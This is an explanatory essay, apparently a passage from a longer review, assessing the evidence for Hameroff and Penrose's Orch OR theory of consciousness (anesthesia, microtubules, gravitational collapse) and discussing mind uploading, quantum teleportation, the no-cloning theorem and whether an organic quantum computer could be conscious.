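Results from four other rats, which never received epothilone B, suggest that tolerance mattered more. After about 70 days of repeated anesthesia, they also took 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness than at the start. When sessions resumed after a break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection. Over 16 days, that would add 72 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the untreated rats were older and had been through many more sessions. A group that followed the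 main schedule but never received the drug would have been a much better control.

Other studies provide some support. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the result using other drugs that act on microtubules. Breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilizing drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, and their blood pressure rose more when surgeons made the incision. But Khan and colleagues note that these patients did not need significantly more anesthetic.

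Even if the result were secure, it could have an explanation that involves no quantum state. Microtubules carry materials around the neuron, so disturbing them could affect the synapses and reduce brain activity. Khan and colleagues accept that their findings may fit such an explanation, though they think a quantum theory predicted them more directly.

Isoflurane also has many other targets in the brain. It strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, and mice with altered GABA receptors respond to it differently. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies another target, the protein RyR1. A review, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes how isoflurane reduces the energy supply at nerve endings and disrupts the recycling of the packets that release chemical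 signals. Microtubules could contribute to anesthesia without being isoflurane's main target.

### Testing gravitational collapse

None of these experiments tests Penrose's idea that gravity makes superpositions collapse. The most relevant experiment tested a similar theory by Lajos Diósi, in which collapses jostle particles at random and should make charged ones give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain shields the instruments from cosmic rays, and did not find the predicted amount. Gassab and colleagues conclude that the experiment refuted Diósi's model but not Penrose's, which predicts no such radiation.

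The defense is legitimate, because failing to find something a theory never predicted does not refute the theory. But for the same reason, the search does not support Penrose either. His account of the process is less complete than Diósi's, so experimenters have fewer predictions to check.

Watching a superposition disappear in a microtubule would not be enough either, because ordinary decoherence, caused by contact with the surroundings, also makes a superposition look as though it has given way to one definite outcome. An experimenter would have to rule out decoherence of this kind and show that the timing of the loss matched Penrose's formula. According to Tegmark, the effect of quantum gravity is in some cases more than 20 powers of ten weaker than other sources of decoherence.

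Even if the timing matched, the outcomes might be random, but Penrose's argument from Gödel and Hameroff's account of free will both require the outcomes to be non-computable.

### Why correlation would not be enough

Suppose researchers found a quantum effect in the microtubules of living people that weakened whenever anesthesia made them unconscious. The effect could still be incidental, with the anesthetic removing consciousness by acting on something else. Like oxygen, it could also be necessary for consciousness without being what experience is made of. Or it might only help the brain compute, as Horsmalahti suggested in his exchange with Hameroff.

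In the Princeton experiment, picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also reduced the transfer of energy to the dye. This is a reason for caution because it suggests that a drug can dampen the effect without being an anesthetic. Kalra and colleagues mention the result only briefly and do not give the measurements.

A comparison of many anesthetics would be more informative. Their strength closely follows how well they dissolve in oil, a pattern known as the Meyer–Overton correlation. If each anesthetic weakened a quantum effect in proportion to its strength, coincidence would be less likely. According to Ma and Wang, researchers have so far found this match only in computer models of tubulin. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes looking for a similar pattern in superradiance. But even a perfect match could arise because these drugs bind to many proteins in similar ways.

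Other evidence comes from xenon rather than microtubules. In mice, forms of xenon whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, are weaker anesthetics than forms without it. This is surprising because nuclear spin normally has little effect on chemistry. The difference could mean that quantum physics matters to how xenon works, but Ma and Wang offer other possible explanations, including spin-sensitive chemical reactions that do not involve microtubules.

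In brain scans of living people, Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez found a signal in time with the heartbeat that they attributed to quantum entanglement. The signal weakened when people fell asleep. Wiest and Puniani treat it as direct evidence of a quantum state related to consciousness. Critics suspect that blood flow and other ordinary effects of the heartbeat explain the signal, and Ma and Wang report that no independent, peer-reviewed study has replicated the result. The signal comes from the nuclei of hydrogen atoms in water, so linking it to microtubules would require further evidence.

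The argument still lacks a reason why a particular collapse should feel like anything. Ma and Wang ask, for example, which collapses would correspond to the redness of red. Wiest has suggested that a single entangled state across many neurons would correspond to a unified experience. That would explain why sights and sounds seem to belong to one mind, but it assumes that the state is conscious.

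## Could consciousness be moved to other hardware?

Hameroff's theory rules out consciousness in classical computers but not in every machine. If experience consists of organized collapses, any device that undergoes the same collapses should have experiences too. Hameroff was imagining how to move a mind into such a device before he met Penrose.

### Minds in orbit

Hameroff described how a mind might be moved to other hardware in the closing chapter of *Ultimate Computing* (1987), a chapter he reprinted in a 2009 post for the Lifeboat Foundation. In 1987 he still thought that microtubules processed only classical information, so moving a mind meant reading the states of its tubulins and reproducing them elsewhere. He suggested reading them through a small window in the region of the hippocampus, where memories enter the brain and where, he wrote, radiation from outside the skull penetrates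 most easily. Lasers, sound probes, or tiny self-replicating machines that attach to tubulin might do the reading.

The receiver would have to hold information from about 10¹⁵ tubulins, each changing state a billion times a second. Hameroff's count of ten million tubulins per neuron gives 10¹⁸ for a whole brain, a thousand times more. He considered building the receiver from nanoscale automata, perhaps superconducting ones, or from real microtubules grown with the patient's own genes. A living array would need constant chemical care, which he thought might become a new branch of anesthesiology. A large one would also collapse under its own weight, so he proposed keeping it in orbit. People with terminal illnesses could deposit their minds in these "consciousness vaults," and several minds might mingle in one array to prevent loneliness, though Hameroff called all this science fiction.

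In 2009 he presented the arrays as a lifeboat, in case something destroyed people's consciousness without changing their behavior. He added that the chapter "in retrospect also applies to quantum processes." That is doubtful, because a probe that reads a superposition collapses it and records only one definite outcome. With a classical state, a probe can read it without changing it, and engineers can then copy it into any number of arrays. The 1987 procedure would therefore destroy the quantum state that Orch OR links to experience without capturing it.

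### Teleporting a qubit

Quantum teleportation avoids this problem because it moves a quantum state without revealing what the state is. Hameroff proposed it for uploading in June 2013 at Global Future 2045, a congress in New York. The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded to move human personalities into artificial bodies, organized the congress. Hameroff gave the talk, "How Human Consciousness Could Be Uploaded Via Quantum Teleportation," with Penrose, who appeared by video. According to Dambrot, the plan was to send qubits from the brain's microtubules to a different physical system.

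Physicists worked out how to teleport a qubit in 1993 and have since done it with photons and atoms. Suppose a tubulin is in the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine how much of each state it contains. Nobody knows what they are. Teleportation would take four steps:

1. An engineer prepares two more qubits as an entangled pair, in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Neither has a definite value, but if someone measured both, the results would always agree. One qubit goes next to the tubulin and the other goes into the receiving device.
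2. An instrument measures the tubulin and its new neighbor jointly. The measurement shows how the two are related, but not whether either one is 0 or 1. It has four possible results, each with a probability of one in four.
3. The engineer sends the result to the receiving device as two classical bits.
4. The device uses those bits to choose a correction for its own qubit, which is then in the tubulin's original state.

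| Bits sent | Receiving qubit before correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | α of state 0, β of state 1 | None |
| 01 | β of state 0, α of state 1 | Swap 0 and 1 |
| 10 | α of state 0, −β of state 1 | Reverse the sign of state 1 |
| 11 | −β of state 0, α of state 1 | Swap 0 and 1, then reverse the sign of state 1 |

The four results are equally likely whatever α and β are, so an eavesdropper who intercepted the two bits would learn nothing about the tubulin. The device needs those bits to make the right correction, so teleportation is never faster than an ordinary signal.

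The joint measurement destroys the original state. It leaves the tubulin and its neighbor in one of four standard entangled states, none of which depends on α or β.

### Why a quantum mind could have no backup

Other speakers at the congress discussed living in several bodies at once. Dambrot noted that teleportation would make this impossible because, by the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

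The proof is short. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. Given |0⟩, it would produce |00⟩, and given |1⟩, it would produce |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a superposition of inputs leads to the same superposition of outputs. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the machine would therefore produce

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two independent copies of the original would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

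These are the same only if α or β is zero, in which case there was no superposition to copy.

Dambrot suggested that physicists might revise the no-cloning theorem by 2045. They would have to revise quantum mechanics first. Penrose wants to do that, but his change concerns collapse, which ends a superposition and offers no obvious way to copy one.

The no-cloning theorem may matter less for uploading than it seems, because in Orch OR each collapse leaves the tubulins in definite states, which machines can copy. Engineers could in principle read the tubulins just after a collapse, write the results into several arrays, and let each array form its own next superposition. This might let them back up a person, though not a conscious moment in progress.

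Hameroff's work as an anesthesiologist gives another reason to think that teleporting a person's quantum state would be unnecessary. He describes his job as "erasing and restoring consciousness several times per day." If anesthesia stops the orchestrated collapses, no conscious superposition lasts through an operation, yet the same person wakes up afterward. Whatever makes her the same person must then have survived in the ordinary structure of her brain.

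### What teleportation would need

If each of the 10¹⁵ tubulins in the 1987 proposal held one qubit, a transfer would require 2 × 10¹⁵ classical bits, or 250 terabytes. Sending them at 100 gigabits a second would take about five and a half hours. The superpositions in the original version of Orch OR last 25 milliseconds, and the connection would have to be 800,000 times faster to send everything in that time.

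A single conscious moment would be much easier to send. In the original theory, it involves an estimated 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Sending it would take 5 gigabytes of data, which an optical cable could carry in 25 milliseconds. It would be harder to place half of an entangled pair beside each tubulin in a living brain and measure them all before the superposition collapsed. Both the brain and the receiver would have to avoid decoherence throughout, and nobody has shown that microtubules can do so even when left alone.

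Teleportation also requires suitable qubits at the receiving end, because it moves a state without moving any matter. For ordinary quantum computing, these could be of any kind. In Orch OR, however, the time before a collapse depends on how much mass the superposition displaces. If the receiver stored the tubulins' states in photons or superconducting circuits, α and β would arrive intact, but the superposition would collapse at a different time or never reach the gravitational threshold. To produce the same experience, the receiver's superposition would need to displace about as much mass as the one in the microtubules did.

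Even a perfect transfer of qubits would leave behind the brain's classical structure, including its synapses and its connections to the eyes and ears. Hameroff may consider little of this structure essential. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation, Uploading*, an interview by the neuroscientist Michael Cerullo, Hameroff wrote that the best prospect for downloading consciousness was "an array of microtubules without neurons." He did not mention teleportation there, and suggested reading the mind with light or sound, much as he had in 1987.

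Hameroff thinks memories are stored in microtubules rather than synapses. He argued that the proteins in a synapse last only hours or days, while memories can last a lifetime. Cerullo answered that researchers have found long-term changes in synapses that accompany long-term memories. A pattern of connections can also outlast the proteins that form it if the cell replaces them in the same arrangement. Cells also replace tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, so microtubules would need a similar way to preserve a memory.

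### What uploading's advocates answered

Ray Kurzweil spoke at the same congress. When someone asked him about quantum effects in the brain, he replied, "That's wrong, no evidence at all for that," according to *GF 2045* (2013), a blogger's notes from the session. The blogger found him very dismissive of Penrose. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Kurzweil gave a similar answer at the Singularity Summit four years earlier, saying he did not think quantum phenomena were involved in brain processes.

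Kurzweil gave a better reply in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he argued that even if the brain uses quantum effects, nonbiological hardware could use them too. Hameroff has little reason to disagree, since he considered superconducting hardware himself in 1987. But his objection still applies to the usual plan for uploading, which is to run the mind on a classical computer.

Sandberg and Bostrom took a similar position in their 2008 roadmap. They saw no evidence that quantum effects matter to intelligence or consciousness, and thought that if such effects did matter, emulation would be much harder but still possible with a quantum computer. A quantum computer would help with the calculations, because a full classical description of 300 entangled qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Hameroff objects that calculating a collapse does not produce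 one, and this objection also applies to a quantum computer unless its own qubits collapse in the right way.

In a discussion with Hameroff, Cerullo argued that working quantum computers would disprove Orch OR, because the theory implies that their qubits should collapse too early. Hameroff replied that the D-Wave machine they were discussing used electrons, which have so little mass that gravity would take a very long time to collapse them. This is a fair defense, but it means that such a computer could emulate a brain perfectly without a single orchestrated collapse, and so by Hameroff's standard would be no more conscious than a classical computer.

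In *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene proposes finding out by experiment how much detail a brain model needs. Koene, who was the 2045 Initiative's science director, called Hameroff's hypothesis controversial. In his plan, researchers map the brain's structure, measure how each small part turns inputs into outputs, and build a model. If the model falls short, they add detail, such as the activity of non-neuronal glial cells, and try again. Dambrot reports that Koene's talk at the congress also covered how quantum physics "may or may not be relevant."

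This would be a good way to test Hameroff's claim that quantum collapses influence when neurons fire. If he is right, the model's firing should still contain some errors no matter how much classical detail the researchers add. But if collapses produce experience without affecting behavior, a model with no experience would pass every test.

Hameroff thought existing models were already failing. He told Cerullo that researchers should simulate a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims and finds food without any synapses, before attempting a brain. He also asked about OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons. When Cerullo said it was doing fine, Hameroff answered that it had still not reproduced the worm's behavior. The failure of a worm model would not by itself suggest that microtubules were what the model lacked, because a wiring diagram does not give the strength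 of each synapse or the effects of the chemicals around it.

Ken Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, told the congress that "our identity is encoded in the structural connections among our brain's neurons." He works on preserving brains and mapping them with electron microscopes, which can show details of about six nanometers, fine enough to show a microtubule. But any superposition inside the microtubule would be gone long before the tissue reached the microscope. Hayworth acknowledged that researchers do not yet know which synaptic proteins, or which chemical changes to a neuron's DNA, they must preserve to keep a person's memories.

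Hayworth and Hameroff could both be right. The connections between neurons might determine a person's memories and character, while microtubules determine whether that person experiences anything. A preserved brain would then contain enough information to rebuild the person, but only in hardware capable of the quantum collapses that Hameroff says produce consciousness.

### Copies and identity

A conscious upload might still be a different person with the original's memories. According to a post by the Brain Preservation Foundation, discussions of uploading often ignore this possibility. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson considers a traveler who agrees to painless euthanasia on Earth after emailing a complete description of her brain to Mars, where someone builds a copy. It is unclear whether she should expect to wake up there. It is even less clear what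 she should expect if someone builds three copies, or if the original is still alive when the copy wakes.

Aaronson explores a view that would remove many of these puzzles, though he does not claim it is true. On this view, a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events into irreversible records. For example, the quantum state of an ion channel might influence whether a neuron fires, and eventually what the person decides. Because of the no-cloning theorem, nobody could copy all those microscopic details. The email would omit them, so the traveler should not expect to wake up on Mars. Quantum teleportation could in principle send her exact microscopic state, and since it would destroy the original, there would never be two of her.

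The absence of a surviving original cannot be the whole explanation, because euthanizing the original also leaves only one traveler. On this view, survival requires a direct causal link between the original's microscopic state and the new one, which an email does not provide. Someone who thinks that memories and character are enough for survival has no obvious reason to require that link. Aaronson admits that he has no convincing independent argument for the view, and recommends it mainly because it resolves so many paradoxes.

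Aaronson's view does not depend on Orch OR. He told Cerullo that he found quantum gravity effects in microtubules "totally implausible," and he sees no sign that the brain is a quantum computer. In Orch OR, decoherence prevents a conscious moment if it disturbs the superposition too early. On Aaronson's view, a system must produce irreversible decoherence to be conscious, so a quantum computer that protected its emulation from all decoherence would have no experience, however accurate the emulation was.

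Aaronson does not expect the missing details to give the brain special powers. He thinks a copy made without them could behave like the original person in most situations and fool many people who knew her. Whether the details matter depends on whether the brain has a clean digital abstraction layer, which Aaronson considers an open question. Cerullo thinks neuroscience has largely settled the question, because synapses, which classical physics can describe, appear to hold memory and personality.

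### An organic quantum computer

In November 2025 Hameroff suggested that the first potentially conscious AI would be an organic quantum computer, built from carbon-based molecules. This fits his earlier statement to Cerullo that consciousness occurs in oily regions inside "microtubules and other biomolecules," where electrons spread across ring-shaped groups of atoms and where he believes anesthetics act. Other molecules with similar rings might therefore serve the same function as tubulin.

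Hameroff proposed anesthesia as the test. If his theory is right, a gas that makes people unconscious should also interfere with the computer's quantum activity. Even if many gases did this, and their effects on the machine closely matched their effects on the brain, the result would not show that the machine had been conscious. Anesthesiologists know that their gases remove experience because patients describe what they remember from before and after an operation. A computer could give similar reports simply because the gas had interrupted its processing.

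By then Hameroff had lost interest in storing his own consciousness in a device, because he thought it might survive his death without one. He has speculated that when the brain stops working, the quantum information in its microtubules could disperse into the universe and remain entangled, as a kind of "quantum soul." In his 2013 interview with Singularity Weblog, he argued that scientists who cannot explain consciousness in the brain have no grounds for calling it impossible elsewhere, but their inability to explain it does not make survival after death any more likely.

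The speculation also conflicts with Orch OR, because quantum information dispersed after death would lack the organization and protection that microtubules are supposed to provide. If it could still remain a conscious person, consciousness would not require microtubules or anything like them, and Hameroff would lose his main reason for denying that a classical computer could be conscious.
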